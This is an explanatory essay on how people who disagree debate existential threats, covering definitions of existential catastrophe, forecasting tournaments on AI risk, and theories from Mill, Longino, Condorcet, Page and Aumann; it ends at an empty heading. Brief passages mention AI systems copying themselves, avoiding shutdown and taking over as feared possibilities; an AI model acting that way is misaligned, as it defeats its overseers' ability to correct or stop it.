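# Frameworks for debating existential threats among people who disagree

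## What do people disagree about when they debate existential threats?

An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) top most lists. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critical survey of the academic field that studies such dangers, traces the field to papers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in the early 2000s. The field is small, but its ideas have appeared in a report by the UN Secretary General.

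Informed people can disagree widely about how likely these threats are. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them argue for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that by the end, the worried half gave a median forecast of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the doubters' median was 0.12%.

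A framework for debating existential threats is a set of rules, or an institution, that determines who takes part, how they argue and what the debate produces. The best framework depends on what the parties disagree about, and often they have not worked that out.

### Two meanings of "existential catastrophe"

In the narrow sense, an existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Forecasters need a more precise definition, so Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse as unrecoverable only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years.

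The broad sense also covers the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have held, even if people survive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, argue for it with an imaginary dictatorship. A regime takes over the whole Earth and watches everyone so closely that rebellion is impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans starve. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the takeover did most of the damage. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds a case closer to current worries, in which a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population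 living at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns.

Suppose two researchers both see a 3% chance of human extinction this century and a further 7% chance of a permanent world dictatorship that leaves people alive. If one uses "existential catastrophe" in the narrow sense and the other in the broad sense, the first will put the risk at 3% and the second at 10%. They could then argue about whether the threat is exaggerated even though they hold the same beliefs about the world.

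In the 2023 study, one of the worried participants lowered a forecast partly by moving probability from "existential catastrophe" to AI "takeover", which the study did not count as existential catastrophe if enough people survived. The participant may have been just as worried about AI as before. According to Cremer and Kemp, the media have repeatedly misreported the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, in the broad sense, as the chance of extinction. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* distinguishes extinction risk from existential risk but then says it may use the terms interchangeably. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever that is what they mean.

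The broad sense is also somewhat vague. Cremer and Kemp ask how large the loss must be, and how sure anyone must be that it is permanent, before an event qualifies. They also object that a small, unrepresentative group chose the definitions. Greaves raises two problems for the narrow sense. She points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can matter. She adds that if successors with equal intelligence and capacity for well-being replaced humans, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster. People who disagree about that last point will describe the same AI future in very different terms.

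### The vocabulary of forecasting

A forecast probability is a person's numerical estimate of how likely an event is to happen by a given date. Someone who says 5% thinks the event is unlikely but possible, and that 19 to 1 would be fair odds against it.

Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "10%" about a hundred different events and about ten occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10%. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who knows only that it rains on one day in five can say "20%" every morning and be well calibrated, but the forecast won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

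Most of the numbers in this debate come from domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts, such as virologists or AI safety researchers, work professionally on the threat in question. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within about two years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, notes that the organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people alive and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It is unclear whether the Black Death would have counted as a catastrophe, since its deaths stretched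 over decades.

Convergence is a narrowing of the gap between two parties' beliefs, whatever its cause. Over the eight weeks of the 2023 study, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but discussion seems to explain only part of the drop. Of the six people who lowered their forecasts, only one cited something that sounds like a lesson from the argument itself, a better grasp of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Three cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring, one was the participant who had shifted probability to "takeover", and one gave no reason. People can also converge because they are tired or wish to be polite, and two groups can converge on a falsehood.

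### Five kinds of disagreement

Definitions are the cheapest kind to repair, once somebody notices the problem. The two researchers with their 3% and 10% need only compare notes.

Disagreements about facts concern how things stand now. Two virologists may disagree about what share of people who catch a certain bird flu die of it, because mild cases never reach a hospital and so aren't counted. A blood survey for past infections would narrow their disagreement.

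Causal models are people's beliefs about what causes what. Two analysts can agree on how many warheads each country has and still disagree about whether smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years, or whether the survivors could rebuild. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) documented a similar disagreement about AI by comparing what two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, said in separate podcast interviews. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they broadly agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually, and many well-behaved systems to contain the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to rewrite themselves and to fail in ways that leave no second chance.

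Some people agree on the facts but weigh arguments differently because they have different standards of evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several logical steps. The doubters distrusted such arguments about the future and wanted to see real systems do something dangerous, such as copy themselves and avoid shutdown. It is uncertain whether this is a settled difference in temperament. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a model of why it will happen, while the other side can point to the record. If so, the worried participants may rely on long arguments because their position requires them, and might demand demonstrations on another topic. The study covered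 only AI, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

The remaining kind of disagreement is about values. Greaves shows that the common assumption that extinction would be terrible depends heavily on moral theory. If the goodness of the world is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, extinction would destroy an enormous amount of it. The implications are less clear if an outcome can be bad only when it is bad for a particular person, since people who never exist cannot lose anything. Others give so much weight to preventing suffering, or to the harm humans do to animals, that they doubt extinction would be bad at all. People with different values also disagree about catastrophes that humanity would survive. Cremer and Kemp observe that if a nuclear war permanently ended industry, someone whose hopes rest on technological progress would consider it a calamity, while someone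 who cares most about freedom or equality might not see why.

Koçak and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of disagreement is in debates about AI. They used language models to extract arguments from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and paired optimists with pessimists about extinction. They then looked for the root of each dispute, meaning a disagreement that would remain if the others were settled. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and values 11.1%, which leaves about 4% for definitions.

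Their categories differ slightly from the five above. They treat forecasts as a separate type and have no category for standards of evidence, so some of the forecast disputes may really be about what kind of argument to trust. Guests on a technology podcast are also an unusual sample. Speakers left their value premises unstated 42.5% of the time, so the models had to infer them. Human reviewers approved nearly all of a sample of 200 extracted arguments, but the inferred values are still guesses about what speakers would have said. A study by Rosenberg and colleagues makes the low share for values more believable. They had the disputants argue with each other for two months on an online forum and in video calls, and also traced the disagreement mainly to expectations about how AI and society will develop. It would be rash to apply these percentages to debates about nuclear war or pandemics.

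### Why the usual remedies are weak here

Koçak and colleagues match each kind of dispute to a remedy: data for facts and forecasts, critical tests for causal claims, translation for definitions, and reframing or negotiation for values. Most sciences rely heavily on data and critical tests to settle disputes, but both are scarce in debates about existential threats.

Human extinction has no past cases from which to estimate its probability, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. Forecasts of other rare events are also very hard to check. Suppose the true probability of a certain kind of disaster is 1%, and a forecaster says 0.1%. Over a hundred independent questions of that kind, there is still a 37% chance (0.99^100) that no disaster occurs, and the forecaster will look accurate despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director,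 concedes in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events well.

Feedback also comes too late. In one large forecasting competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days, whereas a question about 2100 won't resolve for more than seventy years. Shorter questions can stand in for the long one, and the participants in the 2023 study searched hard for good ones. Karger reports that the best they found would narrow a gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025,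 so the early results don't favor either group.

When direct evidence is missing, forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose frequency gives a first estimate. They disagree about which reference class fits AI. The doubters in the 2023 study relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group drew on the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both patterns are real, and past cases can't show which one AI will follow.

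Some evidence is dangerous to publish. A biologist who believes that an engineered virus could kill most of humanity may believe it because she knows a method. Publishing the method might persuade her critics but also help an attacker, so they have to either trust her or remain unconvinced without seeing the evidence. In theory, people can sometimes reach agreement without exchanging their evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from identical beliefs and their conclusions are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on groups whose members can each act alone, explains that this result helps little in practice because real people start from different beliefs, and the obstacles to sharing data also make it hard to share honest estimates.

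Money and reputation can also influence people's positions. Cremer and Kemp calculated in December 2021 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by two billionaires, had given $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI. Researchers who depend on such grants have a reason to find the risks large, while people who build and sell AI have a reason to find them small. Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2023 study, and its staff recommended participants for the worried group. These incentives make it harder to find someone to ask who has nothing to gain, though they don't make any particular claim false.

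### Three aims that pull against each other

People who design a framework may want it to bring the group closer to the truth, include the relevant views, or treat the people who hold those views with respect. Most would like all three, but in practice they have to choose among them.

When a laboratory proposes to make a virus spread more easily in order to study it, the people who live nearby have a relevant view because they would bear some of the risk. But averaging their guesses about the chance of a leak with those of biosafety engineers will probably make the estimate worse. Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of risks from the ethics of which futures are worth having. A similar separation could partly solve this problem by asking the engineers how likely a leak is and asking everyone what chance of a leak is acceptable, though someone would still have to decide which questions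 are technical.

Keeping a debate respectful can exclude some people. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited participants partly for being collaborative, and moderators stepped in when exchanges turned combative. This probably helped opponents learn to summarise each other's arguments, which they did well. It also kept out bad-tempered people with strong arguments, and we don't know what they would have added.

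Respecting participants can also make it harder to find the truth. Rosenberg and colleagues refer to them only by aliases to preserve anonymity, so readers of the report can't check what each participant stood to gain from being believed.

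## Why should opposed views bring a group nearer the truth?

People who set up debates about existential threats usually assume that opponents improve each other's thinking. Philosophers and mathematicians have defended that assumption in several ways, some of which work only if the opponents talk to each other, while others work best if they don't.

### Mill's case for hearing opponents

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill starts from the fact that people make mistakes. Anyone who silences an opinion because they think it is false treats their own certainty as a guarantee that they are right. Mill considers the objection that governments always act on fallible judgement, and that this is no reason to stop levying taxes. He answers that it is reasonable to act on a belief when everyone has had the chance to refute it and no one has. A government that forbids people to challenge a belief therefore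 gives up its own reason for trusting it.

Mill then supposes that the opponent is wrong, and still wants him heard. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he writes, because a person who can't answer the objections has no ground for preferring either opinion. The objections have to come from people who believe them and will argue for them as hard as they can, not second-hand from one's own teachers. Where no such people exist, Mill would have someone invent their arguments.

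John Stuart Mill thought it more common for each side to hold part of the truth than for one side to be entirely right. He judged Rousseau further from the truth than the eighteenth-century admirers of civilisation, but Rousseau had noticed harms of artificial society that they had missed. In a dispute about nuclear war, one analyst could easily be right that smoke would ruin harvests while another is right that survivors would find more food than the first expects. A good estimate of the deaths would have to account for both.

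Mill argues that persecution can defeat a true opinion. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. In his view, a true opinion's only advantage is that, over the ages, people tend to rediscover it. This offers little reassurance about extinction, because a mistake might leave nobody to rediscover the truth. Mill also says people correct their errors through experience together with discussion of what it means, but nobody can learn from the experience of human extinction.

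Mill also admits that free discussion often makes partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. The benefit goes to calmer bystanders. If that is right, judging a debate only by whether the debaters changed their minds overlooks the people it helps. Mill supports the claim with observation but no measurements, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis. He also argues that dissenters must be free to speak, which doesn't settle how many of them belong on a panel.

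### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino explains why scientists in particular need critics. Data can't settle by themselves which theory is right, because scientists need background assumptions to connect the two. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino gives the example of a hormone that is correlated with a behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who already assumes that hormones regulate such processes and aren't by-products of them. People seldom state assumptions like this, and colleagues who share them are unlikely to notice them, but a critic with a different outlook might. Similarly, the worried group in the 2023 study of AI risk cited the extinction of large mammals, which is evidence about AI only for someone who assumes that intelligence made humans so dangerous.

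Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, lists four features a community needs before its consensus counts as knowledge. It must have recognised venues where people can criticise evidence, methods and reasoning. There must be uptake, meaning that the community does more than tolerate dissenters and changes its beliefs over time in response to criticism. It needs public standards, so that critics can show why an objection matters to the community's own goals. Finally, it needs equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from argument among all the relevant perspectives and not from money, political power or the exclusion of dissenters.

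Longino later renamed the last feature "tempered equality". She had never meant that an untrained person should have equal authority on every matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) adds that people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with or respond to criticism. A critic could lose standing, for example, by repeating a point about bird flu without addressing virologists' answer to it. But someone still has to decide whether the answer was adequate, and that person may belong to the side being criticized.

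The requirement of shared standards is hard to meet in debates about existential threats because the parties often disagree about the standards, as the two sides of the 2023 study did. Longino allows people to criticise a standard by appeal to others that they hold fixed for the time being, so the parties need to share only some standards.

She also warns that even in a community that meets her conditions, assumptions that every member shares will escape criticism. They may even gain strength, because they appear to have survived an effective process. She recommends seeking critics from outside the community, though she concedes that the right ones may be out of reach or not yet born.

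Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino reduces objectivity to agreement about standards that vary with context. On that reading, Longino's reason for wanting diverse scientists is political and has little to do with knowledge. This is a serious objection to her theory of objectivity, but it matters less to a reader who only wants to know whether outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss, since that is partly a question of fact that people can test.

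### Condorcet's theorem, and what shared errors do to it

Mill and Longino both expect people to learn from what others say. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a group can do better than its members even if they never speak to each other.

Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability 0.6, and one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, for a total of 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, slightly higher than any one voter's 0.6.

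Condorcet's theorem generalises this. If voters err independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter's chance is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches zero.

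The table gives the chance that the majority is right, to the nearest per cent. In the last column, each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but all of them rely on the same evidence. That evidence is sound on three quarters of questions, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 30% of the time.

| Voters | Right 60% of the time, independent | Right 40% of the time, independent | Right 60% of the time, shared evidence |
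|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

When voters share the same evidence, adding more of them cannot raise the group's chance of being right above 75%. If the evidence is misleading, it misleads nearly everyone, and a larger group is then even more likely to reach the wrong answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't make voters independent. It stops them from influencing each other, but they may still have heard the same witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. A theorist can restore independence in theory by considering only cases in which all these influences are the same. But in some of those cases the influences mislead the voters, who then do no better than a coin toss. This makes it very hard to justify both of Condorcet's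 premises at once, that voters are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and replace the theorem with a more modest one, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. It assumes that voters are competent more often than not across the situations they might face, and that they are all equally competent. The second assumption matters a great deal. If an expert who is right 90% of the time joins two people who are right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 75% of the time. The group would do better to leave the decision to the expert, provided that the others could tell who the expert was.

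Forecasters of human extinction work in a small field and read many of the same papers, so their errors are probably correlated. Nobody can check whether they do better than chance on this subject. Opposed views would help if they came with different evidence and different training, but ten opponents who had all learned their position from the same book would add very little.

The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. Extinction by 2100 will either happen or not, so a forecast of it can be right or wrong. It is less clear that there is a right answer to how much risk a society should accept for cheaper medicines, and if there isn't, a vote on it can't be more or less accurate.

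How the group turns its opinions into action also matters. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a situation that is almost the reverse of Condorcet's, in which any member can go ahead alone. Suppose four well-meaning laboratories each estimate the value of a harmful project, and the harm is about as large as their typical error. The chance that at least one will think the project worthwhile and start it is about one half, and it rises with every laboratory that joins. As the group grows, its most optimistic estimate becomes less accurate, even though its average estimate becomes more accurate.

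### Why averages beat the typical forecaster

Many groups produce numbers, and for these there is a simple identity that the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. Take a set of estimates, and let the crowd's estimate be their average. Then

crowd's squared error = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates.

The variance is the average squared distance between the individual estimates and the crowd's estimate.

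The theorem follows from splitting each person's error into the distance from their estimate to the average and the distance from the average to the truth. If s is one estimate, c the average and t the truth, then s − t = (s − c) + (c − t). Squaring gives (s − t)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − t) + (c − t)². Averaging over everyone removes the middle term, because the distances above the average cancel the distances below it. The average squared individual error is therefore the variance plus the crowd's squared error, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

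Suppose three people estimate how many laboratories in a region work with a certain virus. They say 2, 10 and 30, and the true number is 12. Their average is 14, so the crowd's squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 100, 4 and 324, which average 142.67. The squared distances of the estimates from 14 are 144, 16 and 256, which average 138.67. The crowd's squared error is the difference between these two averages, 142.67 − 138.67 = 4.

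Measured by squared error, the crowd therefore never does worse than its members do on average. It can do worse than its best member, and in this example it only ties with the person who said 10.

The theorem does not imply that adding disagreement improves the average. If a fourth person joins and says 100, the variance rises more than tenfold, to about 1,491. But the average squared individual error rises to 2,043, and the crowd's estimate becomes 35.5, much worse than before. Extra variety helps only when the new errors offset the existing ones, and nobody can tell in advance from the variety alone whether they will.

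Very small probabilities pose a further difficulty because their average depends heavily on the scale used. The ordinary average of the two final medians from the 2023 study, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. Someone who measures errors by ratios, so that being wrong by a factor of ten counts equally in either direction, should average the logarithms instead, which gives about 1.5%. The theorem is true on both scales and doesn't determine which to use.

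### Can diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated searchers on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every searcher had three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11, and moved whenever one of them led to a higher value. In a group, when one searcher got stuck, the next started from that point, and the search ended when nobody could find a higher value. In one version, the ten searchers who did best alone averaged about 92.6 as a group, while ten picked at random averaged about 94.5. The best searchers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

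Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a group chosen at random from a large enough pool of candidates will almost surely beat a group of the same size made up of the top individuals. Two of the conditions are that no one always finds the best solution alone, and that for every inferior solution, someone in the population can improve on it.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both results. She showed that the theorem as stated had a gap, which an extra assumption could fill, and argued, more damagingly, that the repaired theorem is close to trivial. In a large enough pool, the "best" group consists of copies of a single searcher, so it does no better than that searcher alone. The random group contains every kind of searcher, and the assumptions guarantee that together they will always find the best solution. She thought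 the simulation illustrated the well-known usefulness of randomness in computer search.

Daniel Singer replied to the last objection in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He separated diversity from randomness and found that the variety of the steps explained the groups' success. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues tested the result on other landscapes in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). On Hong and Page's random circle, a searcher who does well on one problem has no particular advantage on the next. When neighbouring points have similar values, skill carries over, and groups of the best searchers can do better than random groups.

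Thompson seems right that the theorem alone can't show that a diverse committee will beat experts. The mechanism is real, though, and it helps most when experts share a blind spot and somebody else can recognise an improvement. The second condition is hard to meet because two people who disagree about the chance of extinction have no signal like the one on the circle, where every searcher can see at once whether a new point is higher. They therefore can't be sure which of them should take over from the other.

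### How talk can make a group worse

Communication can spread results that mislead by chance, as well as good evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with models of scientists in a network who choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist tries the method they currently think is better, then revises their opinion based on their own results and their neighbours'. If early results happen to favour the worse method and everyone hears about them, everyone may adopt it. Then nobody tests the better method, so no new evidence about it comes in.

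Zollman compared a complete network, where all scientists see each other's results, with a wheel, where everyone is connected only to a central scientist, and a cycle, where each scientist sees only two neighbours' results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cycle was the most likely to reach the right answer, though it took longer. The complete network was the most likely to settle permanently on the wrong one. Unfavourable results about the better method spread slowly around a cycle, so somebody usually keeps testing it.

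Zollman thinks something like this happened with stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected bacteria early on, but an influential study in 1954 found none in the stomach, and the field turned to the theory that acid caused ulcers. Decades later, a new stain made *Helicobacter pylori* visible. If the acid theory had spread more slowly, more researchers might have kept looking for bacteria.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner showed in 2017 that the effect is fragile. It nearly vanishes if the network has more members, or if one method is clearly better than the other. That confines it to small communities with hard questions, a description that fits the study of existential threats fairly well. However, the scientists in the model learn from repeated trials, which are impossible for most questions about extinction. The model supports letting research groups pursue rival ideas for a while before they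 pool results, but it gives little reason for two people who disagree about nuclear winter to avoid talking.

Zollman found that scientists who start with extreme beliefs also keep unpopular theories under investigation for longer. But a network that combines extreme beliefs with sparse communication may never settle on the truth. The diversity of views has to end, but only after enough evidence has accumulated.

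Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, described a different failure in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002). When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to end up leaning further that way. One reason is that they mostly hear arguments for their own side. If most members of a group suspect that a technology is dangerous, they will mostly give each other reasons to fear it, and each will hear some new ones. Another reason is that people care how they look to the rest of the group, and adjust their positions when they find they are less committed than the others.

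In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this with about sixty residents of two Colorado cities. They put liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs in separate groups. After short discussions of climate policy, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, the liberal groups had generally moved left and the conservative groups right. Opinions within each group had also become more alike, and the members could easily have taken that agreement for progress.

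A mixed group is less exposed to lopsided arguments, which is a good practical reason to invite opponents. But members who think of themselves as two rival teams may listen only to their own side, and each team may then become more extreme.

### When should informed people agree?

If two well-informed opponents still disagree after talking for a long time, it may seem that one of them must be making a mistake. The strongest support for this idea comes from Aumann's theorem, published in 1976. It applies to two people who reason perfectly by the rules of probability and have a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private information. If their posteriors, the probabilities they hold afterwards, are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's number, each knows that the other knows, and so on without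 end.

An example shows how people can reach agreement without sharing evidence. A laboratory alarm has four equally likely causes, and causes 1 and 4 mean that a virus has escaped. The actual cause is 1. Ann knows from a test whether the cause is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben knows from his test only whether it is 4.

Ann knows that the cause is 1 or 2, so she says that the chance of an escape is one half. Ben knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says one third. Ben learns nothing from Ann's number, because she would have said one half whatever her test showed. Ann learns from Ben's number that the cause isn't 4, but she says one half again. If her test had pointed to 3 or 4, she would now know that the cause was 3 and would have said zero. Ben can therefore work out that the cause is 1 or 2, and he moves to one half as well.

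The proof treats Ann's information as sorting the possible states of the world into sets whose members she can't tell apart. Ben's information does the same for him. If both posteriors are common knowledge, both people know that the truth lies in some larger set made up entirely of Ann's sets, and she would give the event the same probability in each of them. That must then also be the event's probability given the larger set. The larger set is also made up entirely of Ben's sets, so the same reasoning applies to his posterior. Because they started from a common prior, the event has only one probability given the larger set, so their posteriors are equal.

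The virus has in fact escaped, but Ann and Ben have agreed on a probability of one half. They made no error, because they could learn nothing more from their evidence. Perfectly rational people can agree and still be ignorant of a good deal.

The weakest premise is the common prior. Without it, two people can see the same evidence, interpret it in the same way, reason perfectly and still end up further apart. If one starts at a 20% probability of catastrophe and the other at 0.12%, and both see evidence that they agree is ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, the rules of probability say the first should move to about 71% and the second to about 1.2%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70. Enough shared evidence would eventually bring them together, but to reach even odds, the second person would need evidence more than 800 times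 likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

Philosophers have asked what people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone with equally good evidence and judgement on the matter. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45, and they have been equally reliable in the past. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their own answer. This is called the conciliatory view, and the main argument for it is that you can't dismiss a peer just for disagreeing with you, since the peer could dismiss you on the same ground.

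Defenders of the steadfast view deny that disagreement always requires such a change. Thomas Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that what a person ought to believe depends on what the evidence supports. If one of two peers has weighed the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, it seems odd that the first should abandon the right answer. Conciliatory philosophers reply that the peer who made the mistake feels just as sure. But their own view seems to require them to lose confidence in it whenever a peer rejects it.

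The restaurant case may also be a poor guide to large disputes. Adam Elga, who defends a conciliatory view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), points out that people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions. Once they set those aside, they may have no independent grounds for regarding each other as peers. The participants in the 2023 study were in a similar position, so the conciliatory view may require them to change their views much less than it appears to.

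If the members of a panel split their differences before they report, the organiser receives the same compromise from each of them and can't see how much they disagreed, so it is better to record their independent opinions first. A person could also move her beliefs towards those of her peers but keep working on her own theory, even for years, while thinking it has only a one in four chance of being true. Zollman's models suggest that a field needs some people who do this.

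Argument may be unable to settle some disputes. Robert Fogelin claimed in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that argument works only against a background of shared beliefs and preferences. In a deep disagreement, the two sides differ in the basic commitments that determine what each counts as a reason. He cited abortion as an example, since two people may agree about all the biology and still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person. He concluded that such parties could persuade each other, but not by rational argument.

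Richard Feldman objected in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005) that suspending judgement can also be a rational way to resolve a dispute, even if neither party wins. People are also poor at telling a deep disagreement from one they haven't finished examining. Someone who says that theoretical arguments about the future never count for anything may accept one about asteroids when pressed.

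### When disagreement outlasts the argument

If two people still disagree after a long exchange, Aumann's theorem implies that at least one of its premises has failed, but not which one. They may have started from different priors, in which case both may have reasoned well. They may doubt each other's honesty or competence. One of them may be stubborn, or the most important argument may never have come up.

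An organiser can sometimes narrow down the cause of a disagreement by checking whether each side can state the other's case well. If they can, misunderstanding is a less likely cause. The opponents in the 2023 study could do this, but their forecasts remained far apart, which suggests they had different priors or different standards of evidence.

Persistent disagreement means that at least one side's method of forecasting can't be trusted in general. Over a hundred comparable questions, people who say 20% expect about twenty catastrophes and people who say 0.12% expect fewer than one, so they can't both be well calibrated. But their disagreement is no reason to think that the question has no answer. Onlookers may also have learned from the debate, and the participants may now know exactly where they disagree.

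If all 22 participants had finished with a forecast of 5%, their agreement would also have been much weaker evidence than 22 independent forecasts, because they had spent eight weeks reading the same papers and each other's posts.

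## Whose views should be included, and on what terms?

If people who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, a debate about existential threats needs some people who have read other things, and somebody has to choose them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp started a long quarrel about that choice in 2021, when they argued in *Democratising Risk* that a small group with unusual values had shaped the whole field. Both were insiders, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

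### The case against the "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Kemp say that what they call the techno-utopian approach has dominated the field since it began. This approach combines total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by their total well-being, with transhumanism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists want people to use technology to live longer and become smarter and happier. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run.

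Cremer and Kemp don't claim that every author holds all of this. As evidence of dominance, they point out that two of Bostrom's papers together had 1,046 citations by May 2021, while a 2018 paper with a rival approach had 24. The comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, since Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013 and there had been much more time for others to cite them.

Their next premise is that few people hold these values. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. When a transhumanist association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither figure measures what the public believes, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanism if asked. Still, probably few people hold all three beliefs.

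Cremer and Kemp then argue that these values have shaped the field's definitions. Bostrom counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Ord's definition mentions only humanity's "potential". He proposes that people first make the world safe and then decide together, in a "Long Reflection", what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without knowing what it is. They concede that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so this objection is much weaker against the narrow sense of "existential catastrophe" than against the broad one.

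Finally, they argue that policies built on such definitions are dangerous. If failing to develop technology is a catastrophe, banning a dangerous technology doesn't look like a solution. Ord rated AI the largest risk of the coming century but recommended research on safe AI instead of a halt. Bostrom has described a world so vulnerable to new inventions that only constant surveillance of everyone could protect it. Governments already use emergencies to seize power, and the threat of extinction would give them the strongest excuse to do so.

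Bostrom presented the vulnerable world as a hypothesis and discussed the dangers of surveillance himself. Cremer and Kemp answer that he published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications. But their examples don't show that unrepresentative values are the problem, because popular fears can produce reckless policy too. One of the examples is the Patriot Act, which an elected Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

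### What Cremer and Kemp would change

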